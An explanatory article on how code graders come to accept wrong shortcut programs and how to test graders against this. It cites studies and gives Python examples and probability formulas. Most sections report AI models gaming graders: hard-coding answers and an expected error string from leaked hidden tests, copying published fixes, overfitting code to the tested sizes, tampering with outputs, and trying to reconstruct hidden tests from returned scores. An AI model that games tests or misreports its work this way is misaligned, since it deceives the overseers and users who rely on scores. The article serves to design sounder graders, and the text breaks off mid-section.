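# How code graders come to accept wrong shortcut programs, and how to test a grader for it

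## How a program is graded by running it

A code grader is software that runs a submitted program and decides whether it passes, or what score it gets. Programming contests use graders, as do university courses for homework and researchers measuring how well AI models write code. Graders save time, since an expert may need an hour to read a program closely enough to be sure of it, while a computer can run it on a hundred inputs in seconds. But the result depends only on the inputs the grader tries, so a grader can pass a shortcut program, which produces the expected output without doing the computation the task asks for, for instance by printing stored answers.

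### One grading run, in order

Grading starts from a specification, a statement of what the program must do for every allowed input. For example, a simple specification might require a program to take a list of 1 to 1,000 whole numbers, each between minus one billion and one billion, and return the largest. These limits are part of the specification, so a program can crash on an empty list and still be correct.

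The author of the problem then prepares the test inputs, such as [4, 9, 1], [-5, -2] and a list of a thousand random numbers. Careful authors pass each input through a validator, a small program that rejects any input outside the stated limits. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models write contest problems and their tests. The paper treats the validator as the system's foundation, since a malformed input can crash a correct program.

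Each test input also needs an expected output. The author gets it by running a reference solution, a program the author takes to be correct, and storing what it returns. If the reference solution is wrong, the stored answers are wrong too, and the grader will fail correct programs and pass those that share the mistake. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of grading errors by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of short programming problems. For newly written problems, *AutoCode* guards against this by requiring a second, slow, brute-force solution to agree with the efficient reference on every test before the system accepts the problem.

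*Idea First, Code Later* (2026), a study of language models on 83 contest problems, describes the usual way to grade a submission by running it. The grader first compiles the program. If compilation fails, grading ends with the verdict "compile error". Otherwise, the grader runs the program on each test under time and memory limits. The program fails if it exceeds either limit or crashes. If it finishes, the grader compares its output with the reference output, and any mismatch means "wrong answer". The program passes only if it gets every test right within the limits.

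Grading details vary. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) used at most three tests per problem, all of them public, with five seconds for each. Success on those tests is called a "pass", and so is success on a contest's full official test suite.

The checker is the part of the grader that decides whether an output is acceptable. If the task is to find the largest number in a list, the checker only has to test whether two numbers are equal, but many tasks need more. One contest problem in *Idea First, Code Later* asks for a seating plan that puts every computing student next to an arts student. Any such plan is right, so a checker that accepted only the reference plan would fail most good answers. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025), a system for generating tests, calls for a custom checker when a task has several valid outputs, when its answers are decimal numbers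 with a permitted error, or when the output format is free. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), Deng, Li and colleagues had to write custom checkers for six of the 39 contest problems they used.

Benchmarks built from real software projects have the same parts, but the parts are larger. In DeepSWE, a set of 113 engineering tasks on the benchmark site Harbor, the specification is a file of instructions that the AI agent reads, and the submission is a change to an existing code base. The grader adds its tests only at grading time, and the agent has no access to the reference solution. The checker in these tasks is the set of assertions inside the tests, which are lines of code that raise an error when a result is not what the test's author expected.

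### The verdict as a formula

Write x₁, …, xₙ for the test inputs and y₁, …, yₙ for the expected outputs. Let p(xᵢ) be what program p returns on input xᵢ, let t(p, xᵢ) be the time it takes, and let T be the time limit. The checker C gives 1 for an acceptable output and 0 for any other. Then:

**p passes if and only if C(xᵢ, p(xᵢ), yᵢ) = 1 and t(p, xᵢ) ≤ T for every i from 1 to n.**

People often take a pass to show that the program runs, that its output depends on its input, and that its output is right for every allowed input. These are different claims, and four programs for the largest-number task make the differences visible:

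```python
def correct(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best

def constant(xs):
    return 7

STORED = {(8, 3): 8, (5, 12, 6): 12}

def lookup(xs):
    return STORED.get(tuple(xs), 0)

def length_keyed(xs):
    return len(xs)
```

The first program is correct. The constant program returns 7 for every list. The lookup program returns stored answers for certain lists and 0 for the rest. The length-keyed program returns the number of items in the list. The input [2, 5, 1] is enough to show that the last three are wrong, because the correct answer is 5 and they return 7, 0 and 3.

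All four programs run, and all but the constant program have an output that depends on the input, but only one is correct. So a program that runs may still give the same output for every input, and one whose output depends on the input may still be wrong. A constant output can also be correct, because some tasks have the same right answer for every input. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of how to detect shortcuts while a model is writing code, reports two such cases, in which an automatic judge flagged programs with a constant output as shortcuts even though the constant was the correct answer for every input.

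The formula establishes none of the three claims beyond the tests that the grader ran. A program may finish quickly on every list in the test suite and still exceed the time limit on a longer list that the specification allows. If it passes two tests with different expected outputs, its output depends on the input in those two cases, but this doesn't show what it does on other inputs. The tests also leave correctness unchecked on almost all inputs, since the specification above allows about four billion billion lists of just two numbers and no test suite tries more than a tiny fraction of them.

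Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, express this with sets. Let B(T₀) be the behaviour that the fixed tests check, B(P) the behaviour that the task description requires, and B(G) the behaviour of the reference solution. For a well-formed task,

**B(T₀) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G).**

The tests check part of what the task requires. The reference solution does everything required, plus some incidental things the task leaves open, such as the exact wording of an error message. A passing program is guaranteed to meet the requirements only on B(T₀), the behavior the tests check, so any errors it has are in the rest of B(P), the behavior the task requires.

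A program that gives a wrong output on even one allowed input is wrong, whatever it does on other inputs. But failing to find such an input doesn't prove that the program is correct, as Deng and colleagues point out. One of the collections they used holds 1,046 faulty programs from the Universal Online Judge, a contest site. Every one of them had passed the standard tests before another user found an input that broke it.

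### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

A grader makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong program, and a false rejection when it fails a correct one. Much of the literature calls these false positives and false negatives. *Introducing FrontierCode*, which presents a coding benchmark from Cognition, a company that builds coding agents, traces false acceptances to incomplete tests and false rejections to tests that are too specific or that require behaviour nobody asked for.

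The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong programs that the grader accepts. Even when this rate is low, a large share of the accepted programs can be wrong if most submissions are wrong. Zhou and colleagues compared the verdicts of their generated tests with official contest verdicts on 195,988 human submissions, half of them correct. Their tests accepted 3.7% of the wrong programs and rejected 14.1% of the right ones. At those rates, if a weak programmer submitted 1,000 programs and 900 were wrong, the grader would accept about 33 wrong programs and about 86 right ones, so more than a quarter of the accepted programs would be wrong.

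### Public tests, hidden tests and hidden requirements

Public tests are the ones the program's author can see, such as the sample inputs printed under a contest problem. Hidden tests are inputs and expected outputs that the author is not shown. Hiding them is meant to stop the author from fitting the program to the tests instead of to the specification. Anyone who can read the test list can write the lookup program above in a minute. AI models write such code too. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Hamin and Edelman list test-specific logic among the tricks they found in the records of coding evaluations.

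Hidden tests also catch honest mistakes that the visible ones miss. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that, across four ways of generating code, between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test, for function and for security, failed the hidden tests. One of these programs, a checker for web addresses, failed on addresses with deeply nested subdomains.

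Every verdict a grader returns reveals a little about its hidden tests, which is one reason to limit the number of verdicts. In the contest setting that Deng and colleagues studied, the official judge normally returns a verdict or a score without the failing input, and their case study of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics was limited to 50 submissions per problem. *BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark for server software, tried letting agents query the final tests during development, but returned only pass or fail and the phase in which the failure occurred. Publication reveals more than verdicts do. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug-fixing tasks from public projects, does not show models its tests. Yet OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model examined could reproduce the original human fix,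 or exact details of the problem statement, for some of the tasks.

A grader can fairly hide its test cases, but it should not test for hidden requirements, which is an easy mistake to make by accident. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. If the specification asks for correct handling of all valid files in JSON, a common data format, then a JSON file that the program's author has never seen is a proper hidden test. If the specification asks for JSON and CSV, but the tests also demand a third format, YAML, then the grader is enforcing an unstated requirement. OpenAI gives a real case from SWE-bench Verified. The task asks for a tool to read type hints in Python code, but the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description. A fix that works but uses another name fails before the tests start.

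Hidden requirements cause false rejections, so a grader's author cannot simply add harder tests. *BackendForge* uses a review step in which an AI agent compares each proposed new test with the visible specification and discards any test that demands behaviour the specification does not clearly support.

### Where these graders are in use

Benchmarks are the most visible use of this kind of grading. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported a score of 69.9% on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, against 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* lists 34 tasks in that benchmark. On any benchmark of 34 equally weighted pass-or-fail tasks, each task is worth about three points, so two false acceptances could reverse a lead of that size. OpenAI's *Separating signal from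 noise in coding evaluations* describes benchmark scores as an input to the company's deployment and safety decisions. Some newer benchmarks no longer rely on tests alone. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes one that adds a rubric written by a project's maintainers.

Buyers and developers also use the same scores to choose a model, so false acceptances can distort that choice. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the Center, notes that grading loopholes penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions more closely. A model that attempts the task as intended and sometimes fails can rank below one that takes shortcuts.

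Selection also happens on a smaller scale, among programs instead of models. A system may generate many candidate programs for one problem, test them, and keep one that passes. A false acceptance then puts a wrong program into use. It can also make a system that revises its program until it passes stop too early, with the fault still in place.

The last use is training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several programs for a problem, a grader scores each one 1 or 0, and the training procedure makes the model more likely to write programs like the higher-scoring ones. Gupta and Joshi observe that the standard procedure amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong programs. When a grader accepts a wrong program during training, the model therefore learns to write more programs like it, while the same mistake in a benchmark only makes the reported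 score wrong.

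## Why wrong programs can pass every hidden test

A wrong program has to pass the hidden tests before anyone ranks it or trains on it. Hidden tests work well against the simplest lookup programs, which store only the examples in the problem statement. *X-Coder* (2026), a study of training models on contest problems, examined 700 programs written by a trained model and found 60 that contained stored sample answers or a fixed guess. Of these, 59 failed every hidden test, and the other passed because it also contained a correct algorithm.

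Some wrong programs pass even though their author, whether a person or a model, knows nothing about the hidden tests. This can happen because one answer is right for most inputs or because the test inputs follow a pattern. Other wrong programs pass because the author has found out the answers to tests that were supposed to be hidden.

### When one answer is usually right

A constant program passes a test whenever its one output happens to be the right answer. Let m be the probability that a random test has the most common answer. The best constant program returns that answer, so it passes one test with probability m. If the grader uses n independent tests, the program passes all of them with probability

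**P(pass) = mⁿ.**

With two equally common answers, m is 0.5, and the program passes a suite of 20 tests about one time in a million. When m is 0.95, it passes a suite of 20 tests 36% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 59 tests, and reducing it to one in a million takes 270.

Tasks with m near 0.95 are easy to find. About 5% of the whole numbers up to a billion are prime, so a prime-testing program that always returns "no" is right on about 95% of random numbers in that range.

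The test generator can raise m further. Suppose a program must report whether a list of up to 1,000 numbers contains a repeat, and the generator fills each list with random values between minus one billion and one billion. Even a list of 1,000 such values contains a repeat only about once in 4,000 tries, so a program that always returns "no repeat" would pass 20 of these tests more than 99% of the time. Here m is high because of the generator rather than the task, since lists with repeats are easy to write.

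The formula assumes that a program fails if it fails any test. Some graders instead score a program by the share of tests it passes, as the grader in *X-Coder* does during training. A constant program then scores m on average, so always returning "no" in the prime task would score about 95%.

A suite with two tests that require different outputs rejects every constant program, whatever m is. DeepMind's *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced an early model for contest problems, applied this rule. It kept a problem for validation or testing only if the problem had at least five hidden or generated tests with at least two different outputs among them. A checker that accepts any number within a wide margin weakens the rule, since one constant can be close enough to several expected outputs.

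The rule also does not exclude near-constant programs. If 7 is the only prime among the test inputs, a program that returns "yes" for 2, 3, 5 and 7 and "no" for everything else still passes.

### Programs that read only the length

A length-keyed program gives one fixed answer for each input length. Some program of this kind will pass a test suite whenever all tests of the same length have the same answer. This is always the case when each test has a different length, as with three lists of 10, 100 and 1,000 numbers.

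Choosing input lengths at random doesn't help much. If a generator picks 20 lengths at random between 1 and 1,000, all 20 differ about 83% of the time, and then a program that looks up its answer by input length alone can pass the whole suite. Two tests with the same length and different answers are enough to reject every such program, but a suite of this size usually won't contain such a pair by chance.

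That a fitting table exists doesn't mean anyone can write it. Somebody has to fill in the answers, and an author who has never seen the tests normally can't. The exception is a generator that ties the answer to the length. Take the largest-number task again, and suppose the grader's author produces tests like this:

```python
import random

def make_test(n):
    xs = list(range(1, n + 1))
    random.shuffle(xs)
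    return xs
```

Each test is a list of the numbers 1 to n in random order, such as [3, 1, 5, 2, 4] for n = 5. The largest number in every list is n, which is also the list's length. The length-keyed program for this task, `return len(xs)`, therefore passes any number of hidden tests from this generator, even though it ignores the values in the list. The suite still looks varied because five numbers have 120 possible orderings, and for a thousand numbers the count has more than 2,500 digits.

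Drawing the values independently of the length fixes this. If every value is chosen at random from the specification's full range, minus one billion to one billion, the largest number equals the length in at most about one in two billion tests, so a single test almost certainly exposes the program.

The range of values matters too. Lists of 100 random digits from 0 to 9 also remove the link between answer and length, but they allow a different shortcut. The largest digit is 9 in all but about three such lists in 100,000, so a program that always returns 9 would pass almost any test suite made of them.

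Programs written to fit the tested sizes also turn up in practice. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models speed up programs for Apple graphics chips. In each round, a model proposed a new version, and the search kept it only if it scored better than the current one on a few known configurations (input sizes and other settings). The instructions required code that works for any configuration. After the search, Gallego ran the final program on one configuration that was not used in the scoring.

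Of the 53 programs that ran at least 5% faster on the known configurations, 16 did not keep the gain on the new configuration. Most of the 16 still gave correct answers but were slow. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote a Fourier transform with a fast path for size 32 and a slow fallback for every other size. The program ran at 2.95 times the original speed on the tested sizes and at 0.23 times the original speed on the new size.

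Two of the 16 programs gave wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote one of them for dimensions 8, 16 and 32. It ran 10.6 times as fast at those sizes but failed the correctness check at the held-out setting. These programs read their input, so they are not strictly length-keyed. But nobody had asked the models to cheat, and the tests did not check the code for other sizes.

### How hidden answers get out

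A lookup program needs the expected outputs, and there are more ways to get them than reading the test file.

Many hidden tests come from public pages. Codeforces, a contest site, shows test cases on its result pages after a contest ends, and DeepMind collected the hidden tests for its benchmark from those pages. Anyone else can do the same, including a company that gathers web pages to train a model. The site cuts off test cases longer than about 400 characters, so people can copy only the shorter ones in full.

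The model writing a program may also be able to look up the answers. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes an audit at Cursor, which makes a code editor. An AI auditor read 731 records of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of tasks from real software projects. The model had found the published fix on the web in 57% of the records and in the project's stored history in 9%. When Cursor blocked both sources, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

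In most of those cases the grader is right to pass the program, because a copied fix that works is correct, even though the score is then weak evidence of whether the model could have solved the task alone. In one case in the report, however, an agent got hold of the hidden test files and hard-coded the exception string (the text of an error message) that a test expected. The result is a lookup program with one entry, which passes the test whether or not the code handles the error properly. Another agent found a copy of the benchmark on the web with all the hidden tests and reference fixes.

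A model may not need to look up the answers, because they may have been in its training data, as OpenAI's finding on SWE-bench Verified suggests.

Sometimes the problem statement reveals the hidden test. In three of Gallego's tasks it named the held-out configuration by mistake, and several winning programs contained a branch written for that configuration and passed the final check with large gains in speed. Gallego then removed the disclosure and ran the search again, and the four branches that depended on it disappeared. On one task, the speed of GPT-5.5's program on the held-out configuration dropped from 2.31 times the original program's speed to 0.68 times.

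When few answers are possible, a wrong program can pass every hidden test by guessing. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), a study of reward hacking in training, names true/false and multiple-choice questions as tasks where the small number of answers is itself a loophole. Suppose a program scrambles its input into a number and returns "yes" if the number is even and "no" if it is odd. It passes five yes/no tests one time in 32. With ten different programs of this kind, the chance that at least one passes all five tests is about 27%. With 20 tests, that chance drops to about one in 100,000.

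Of the ways a wrong program can pass, a grader's author is most likely to miss repeated scoring, because each score looks harmless on its own. Suppose a grader has 20 yes/no tests, one for each list length from 1 to 20, and reports how many a program passed. Someone submits a table that answers "no" for every length, then changes one entry at a time, keeping the changes that raise the score and undoing those that lower it. After about 20 submissions, the table holds every answer, and the program passes the suite without reading any of the numbers in the lists. If the grader reports only whether the whole suite passed, there are about a million possible tables to try, and almost every submission returns the same "fail".

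This works in the example even if the grader reveals only whether the new table did better than the last one. Gallego proves more generally that a search that gets one such comparison per round can inflate its measured score by an amount that grows as √(k/N), where k is the number of comparisons and N is the number of test instances, provided that programs can recognise which instance they are running on.

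The statistical reason is older than language models that write code. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied machine-learning contests, where teams submit again and again and see their score on the same held-back data each time. If k submissions are all settled independently of the n test items, the probability that any measured score is off by more than ε is at most

**2k · exp(−2ε²n).**

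For 100 submissions and 1,000 test items, the chance that any score is off by more than ten percentage points is less than one in a million. But once a team chooses its next submission based on earlier scores, the submission depends on the test items, and that bound no longer applies. Blum and Hardt propose publishing a new score only when it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, so that teams don't see small accidental gains. DeepMind's researchers used a simpler method and limited submissions to ten per problem.

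Systems that search for better programs are especially exposed to this problem because they submit many candidates to the same evaluator. In *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) found that several evaluators used by earlier systems of this type could be reward-hacked, and they had to correct these evaluators before comparing results.

Hidden tests can still be hard to recover from scores alone. In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) had language models improve rules for packing items into bins and for scheduling jobs. The models knew how the generator made the test instances but did not have the instances themselves. The researchers then searched the records of all 90 runs for attempts to obtain the instances.

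In three cases a model tried to reconstruct the hidden instances from the scores it got back, either by trying different random seeds or by decoding a reference rule. A seed is the number that starts a random generator, and the same seed always produces the same tests, so a correct guess would have given the model the entire suite. All three attempts failed. In one packing run the model reported that it had found the seed, but only 1.1% of its item sizes matched the real ones. With 81 possible sizes, guessing at random would have matched about 1.2%.

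That result is somewhat reassuring about scores, though the models were small and cheap and three attempts are not many. Error messages leaked more information. In an earlier run on a different task, a candidate program used a file path in an error message to find the training data, and later candidates sent back results computed from that data in further error messages. Peng and colleagues responded by cutting the feedback on a failed run to little more than the type of error and its location.

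### Tasks with no input

Some tasks give the program nothing to read. If the task is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100, both of these programs return 5050:

```python
def computed():
    return sum(range(1, 101))

def constant():
    return 5050
```

A program that computes the right number and one that prints it as a constant produce the same output, so a grader that runs them and compares outputs cannot distinguish them. Hiding the expected output does not help, because there is only one test and its answer never changes. The constant program is correct if the specification requires only the right number, but if the specification requires a program that computes the number, the constant program is wrong and the grader still accepts it.

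Project Euler is a public collection of mathematical programming problems like this one, each with a single numerical answer. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, Adikari and Herath (2026) gave 992 of these problems to three low-cost models, Gemini Flash 3, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They told the models to write a Java method for each problem and not to put known answers directly into the code. The models wrote 7,593 methods across eight combinations of model, coding tool and prompt. The researchers sorted the methods using automated analysis of the code, then ran them and compared their answers with the published ones.

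In 1,843 cases the method returned a fixed number that the researchers could check, and 92 of those numbers were right. Nearly all the right ones belonged to early problems, whose answers people have discussed online for years. The fixed numbers matched the published answer 44.3% of the time for problems 1 to 100, but only 0.1% of the time from problem 401 on. An output-only grader would accept every match, even though the code has the same fault in both ranges. On a task with no input, such a grader is protected from this fault only until the answer becomes public.

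Under one of the two prompts, GPT-5.4 mini wrote programs for 792 problems that ignored the problem itself and returned a number calculated from the problem's number with a short formula. The outputs all looked different, so a search for repeated or stored constants would have missed them. None of the 792 was correct. A made-up answer has a fair chance of being right on a yes/no question, but practically none when the answer can be any large whole number.

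Only 19.3% of the answers from methods that attempted the computation were right, and these methods crashed or ran out of time more often than the fakes. A grader that checked only whether an answer arrived on time would have ranked the fakes higher. Adikari and Herath ran each combination once, so the differences between models are uncertain, but the gap between early and late problems is too large to be due to chance.

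### How many random tests are enough

Suppose a program gives a wrong answer on a share e of all inputs. Each random test then has a probability of 1 − e of missing the fault, and n independent tests all miss it with probability

**P(pass) = (1 − e)ⁿ.**

The constant-program formula is the special case where e equals 1 − m. To have a 95% chance of rejecting the program, n must be large enough to reduce the program's chance of passing every test to 5%.

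| Share of inputs that go wrong | Chance of passing 20 tests | Tests for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million | 5 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

The last column is roughly 3 divided by e, so a fault ten times as rare takes about ten times as many tests to detect. If a program passes 299 tests, we can conclude only that it is probably wrong on less than 1% of inputs.

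The figures are for one program. If a system generates 1,000 candidates, each wrong on 1% of inputs, about 50 of them will pass a suite of 299 tests. Rejecting all 1,000 with 95% confidence takes 986 tests. That is manageable because the number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The calculation holds only if no candidate was written in response to the others' test results.

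Even an ordinary bug can have a small e. A common mistake in finding the largest number in a list is to start from `best = 0` instead of the first item. The program then returns 0 for any list of negative numbers. If the generator picks a random length from 1 to 1,000 and random values from minus one billion to one billion, only about one list in 1,000 is entirely negative, and nearly all of those are very short. So e is about 0.1%, and the program passes 20 random tests 98% of the time, although a single test with the list [-5, -2] would catch the bug.

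The bound rests on the assumption that someone draws the tests after the program is finished, and draws them from the inputs that matter. Each shortcut program violates part of this assumption.

The constant program for primes violates the assumption about inputs. It is wrong on only 5% of random numbers, but it is wrong on every prime, and primes are what anyone who needs a prime test cares about. The length-keyed program on shuffled lists is an extreme case of the same failure. Its error rate e is nearly 100% on the lists that the specification allows but exactly zero on the lists that the generator produces, so its chance of passing, (1 − e)ⁿ, equals 1 for every n.

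A lookup program violates the condition that the program is written before the tests are drawn. It is wrong on almost every input, so it would fail fresh tests. But its author built it from the answers to the hidden tests, so it is certain to pass them. Most benchmarks are vulnerable to this because their authors draw the tests once and reuse them for years. The tests are fresh only for programs whose authors have learned nothing about them, either directly or through earlier scores.

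### What one well-chosen test can do

The list [-5, -2] was more useful than hundreds of random lists because the right program and the wrong one give different outputs on it. *When Is Program Structure Required?* (Du, 2026) measures this effect in a small language where a program is a sequence of text replacements. The solver, a language model in most of the experiments, has to find the rules from pairs of inputs and outputs. The solver can see these pairs, unlike hidden tests, but they also rule out wrong programs.

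One reference program replaces `ex` with `azw`, then `wa` with `y`. It turns `dzexa` into `dzazwa` and then into `dzazy`. Alongside four examples that the program leaves unchanged, this pair also fits a program with a single rule, which replaces `exa` with `azy`. A sixth example can then be useful or useless:

| Sixth example | Correct output | Output of the one-rule shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| `iiiexa` | `iiiazy` | `iiiazy` |
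| `wbawex` | `wbayzw` | `wbawex` |

Only the second addition rules out the shortcut. The two look the same on the surface, since their inputs are the same length, their outputs are the same length, and it takes the same number of edits to get from input to output.

Du can be sure that the second addition leaves no one-rule solution, because a computer can check every candidate rule. In any example where the text changes, the string a rule looks for must occur in the input, and the string it puts in must either be empty or occur in the output. Since these strings have at most three letters, the list of candidates is short.

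The choice of the sixth example had a large effect on the models' results. Du built 120 pairs of tasks like this one, in which one task's examples allowed a shortcut and the other's ruled it out. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, found a program that fitted all the displayed examples in 67 of the tasks that allowed the shortcut and 12 of the tasks that ruled it out. Du then ran the programs on two unseen examples, one that the shortcut handles correctly and one that it gets wrong. None of the programs from the tasks that allowed the shortcut got both right, compared with 11 from the tasks that ruled it out. A grader that used only the examples that allowed the shortcut would have reported a 56% success rate, even though every program it accepted failed at least one of the unseen examples.

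Random inputs would have been a poor substitute. Of 3,840 random strings in the study, the reference programs left 3,325 unchanged, so a program that returns its input gives the correct output for about 87% of them.

An example whose input should stay unchanged can be the only one that rules out a wrong program. In another of Du's tasks, the reference program leaves `iyxbdc` as it is. When Du removed this example, a one-rule program that replaces `b` with `dc` fitted all the others, even though it would have returned `iyxdcdc` for the one removed.

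Du also checked an existing archive of 1,008 such tasks and found 23 that a single rule could solve, even though their reference programs used two or three. In one of them, the three-rule reference and the one-rule shortcut agree on all five examples but differ on the input `z`, which the reference turns into `bv` and the shortcut leaves unchanged. In a full language like Python, nobody can list all the shorter programs, so a test author has to think of the shortcut before choosing an input that exposes it.

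## Graders that check only that code runs, or how fast

Unlike the graders described so far, a runtime-only grader doesn't compare a program's output with an expected one. Some accept any program that compiles and finishes without an error. Others score speed, or another quantity they can measure without the expected output. Both kinds are easy to build because nobody has to write a reference solution or store expected outputs. But a grader that checks only for errors can't distinguish a wrong program that runs without one from a right program, and a grader that scores only speed may rank the wrong program higher.

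### Accepting any program that runs

Dropping the checker from the verdict formula leaves this:

**p passes if and only if p finishes on xᵢ without an error and t(p, xᵢ) ≤ T for every i from 1 to n.**

The grader no longer uses the expected outputs yᵢ, so what the program returns doesn't matter. Any constant program that compiles will pass on every task, however many tests are added. A program that always returns 7 is even safer to submit than a real attempt to solve the task, which might crash on an unusual input or run out of time.

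A check like this is still useful because it catches syntax errors and missing libraries. It becomes a problem when someone takes a pass to mean that the program is correct.

In *QTestBench*, Terki, Innan and colleagues (2026) had five language models write test suites for 18 quantum programming tasks, then ran the suites on programs that each task's official checker had labelled right or wrong. One task, Coffee Conundrum, requires a small quantum circuit and comes with two official inputs and their expected outputs. A suite by DeepSeek V3.2 checked that a submission contained the required functions, but never ran it on the official inputs. Solutions whose circuits returned incorrect values passed every test in the suite.

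The researchers asked for three kinds of suite per task, and this was the structural kind, which checks only whether the file is valid Python, loads, and defines the right functions. The result shows how little such a check can establish, not that DeepSeek V3.2 writes careless tests. On another task, a structural suite by GPT-5.4 accepted every correct program and every wrong one.

Structural checks catch some wrong programs. On a third task, Claude Opus 4.6's structural suite rejected two of three wrong programs, presumably because those two didn't load or lacked a function. The model's other two suites, which ran the programs on official inputs, rejected all three.

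### Why doing nothing wins a speed test

A speed grader usually divides the running time of a baseline program by the running time of the submission, so a score of 10 means "ten times as fast". If the grader measures nothing else, a program that does no work gets the highest score. Any correct program for the largest-number task has to read every item in the list, but `return 7` takes the same time for a thousand items as for one. Its speed advantage therefore grows with the length of the list, and a careful author would choose long lists because they make timings more reliable.

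Checking the output as well helps little if the grader always uses the same input, because the program's author can run a correct program once, store the answer and submit a lookup program containing only that answer. Fixed inputs are common in older suites. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of TSVC-2 and PolyBench, two suites for testing compilers. Both use the same arrays every time and verify only a checksum, a single number computed from the output.

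The author doesn't even need to know the input in advance. Graders often run a program once before timing it, because the first run tends to be slower. A program can do the work during this warm-up run and keep the answer:

```python
saved = {}

def cached(xs):
    key = (id(xs), len(xs))
    if key not in saved:
        saved[key] = max(xs)
    return saved[key]
```

Here `id(xs)` identifies the list object in memory, not its contents. If the grader passes the same list each time, every timed run returns the right answer almost instantly. But if someone calls the program on [4, 9, 1], changes the 9 to a 2 and calls it again, it still returns 9 instead of 4.

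### Scores with a missing check

A program can improve measures other than speed by not doing its task. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found two clear cases of this among the evaluators they corrected.

In one task, LLM-SQL, a program must reorder the rows of a table that a language model will read. The model can reuse earlier work when a row begins with the same text as a previous one, so the evaluator gives a higher score when more of this text repeats. One candidate program discarded the table and returned a single long row repeated many times. Every row after the first was a perfect repeat, and the candidate scored 0.994. The best legitimate reordering that the researchers found scored 0.737.

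The evaluator did not check that the output contained the same rows as the input. Comparing the output with one stored answer would not have worked because many orderings are valid, but the evaluator could have compared the input and output tables while ignoring row order.

In the other task, a program has to clean up a noisy signal. The evaluator rewarded smoothness and correlation with the true signal, but did not check the length of the output. A candidate that returned only two samples scored 0.9259. Two samples count as perfectly smooth because a line between two points cannot change direction. Their correlation with any two other points is either 1 or −1, as long as both pairs vary, so only the sign can be wrong.

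That 0.9259 was the top score of the researchers' own system under the original evaluator. Once they enforced the length, its best score fell to 0.7948. The metric is still flawed with the length check in place, because it penalises even the true signal for its natural oscillations. An exact copy of the true signal scores only 0.727, lower than the best program from each of the five systems in the comparison. Farahbakhsh and colleagues did not change the metric, so that their scores would stay comparable with earlier work.

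In a third task, the program had to distribute work before seeing the next recorded workload, but the evaluator replayed the same workloads in the same order every time and returned whatever the program printed. Candidates printed their inputs, and later candidates contained hard-coded answers. The best score rose from a legitimate 0.153 to 0.201, a gain small enough to be mistaken for a real improvement.

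### An audit of very large speedups

In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to speed up 12 slow C programs, testing seven combinations of model and coding tool. The benchmark has hidden correctness tests, but the researchers warn that passing them is not enough. After the first round, they read the records of a few runs with speedups so large that ordinary optimisation could hardly explain them.

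They identified seven shortcuts. The names in the third column are the paper's own.

| Model and coding tool | Task | Shortcut | Speedup after re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, OpenCode | Text processor | Answer synthesis | 11.9× |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | Text processor | Answer synthesis and output tampering | 10.3× |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | Build performance | Semantic bypass | 1.1× |
| GPT-5.5, OpenCode | Build performance | Semantic bypass | 1.2× |
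| GPT-5.5, Codex | Sparse solver | Answer synthesis | 13.1× |
| Kimi-K2.6, OpenCode | Sparse solver | Answer synthesis | 1.0× |
| GPT-5.5, OpenCode | Climate model | Build-artifact substitution | Discarded |

The climate-model program had a raw speedup of 110×, and no valid result replaced it. Raw speedups for the other six included 107.9× and 492.8×, but none exceeded 13.1× when the researchers re-evaluated them under stricter rules. The highest verified speedup in the study was about 23.5×.

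The two sparse-solver results show that a shortcut can hide a large difference between agents. Both agents used the same shortcut, but when the rules excluded it, one made the solver 13 times as fast and the other achieved no speedup.

The stricter rules give an idea of what agents might try. One rule requires a dictionary lookup to return a value that the program stored, not one derived from the key. Suppose a benchmark stores 34 under key 17, 36 under key 18, and so on. A program could then skip the storage and double the key instead. It would return the right answer throughout the benchmark but fail for anyone who stored other values.

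The line between a shortcut and good engineering isn't always clear, since engineers often tune a program to the data it will process. Cui and colleagues suggest asking whether the gain would remain if someone replaced the benchmark's data with equivalent data. A single expert judged the suspicious cases, and the audit was not exhaustive, so it may have missed some.

### Changing the inputs and checking again

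*HPCAgent-Bench* runs that check automatically on every submission. In each of its 722 tasks, an agent has to speed up a kernel, a small piece of code that does heavy computation. Several of its defences apply to any speed grader.

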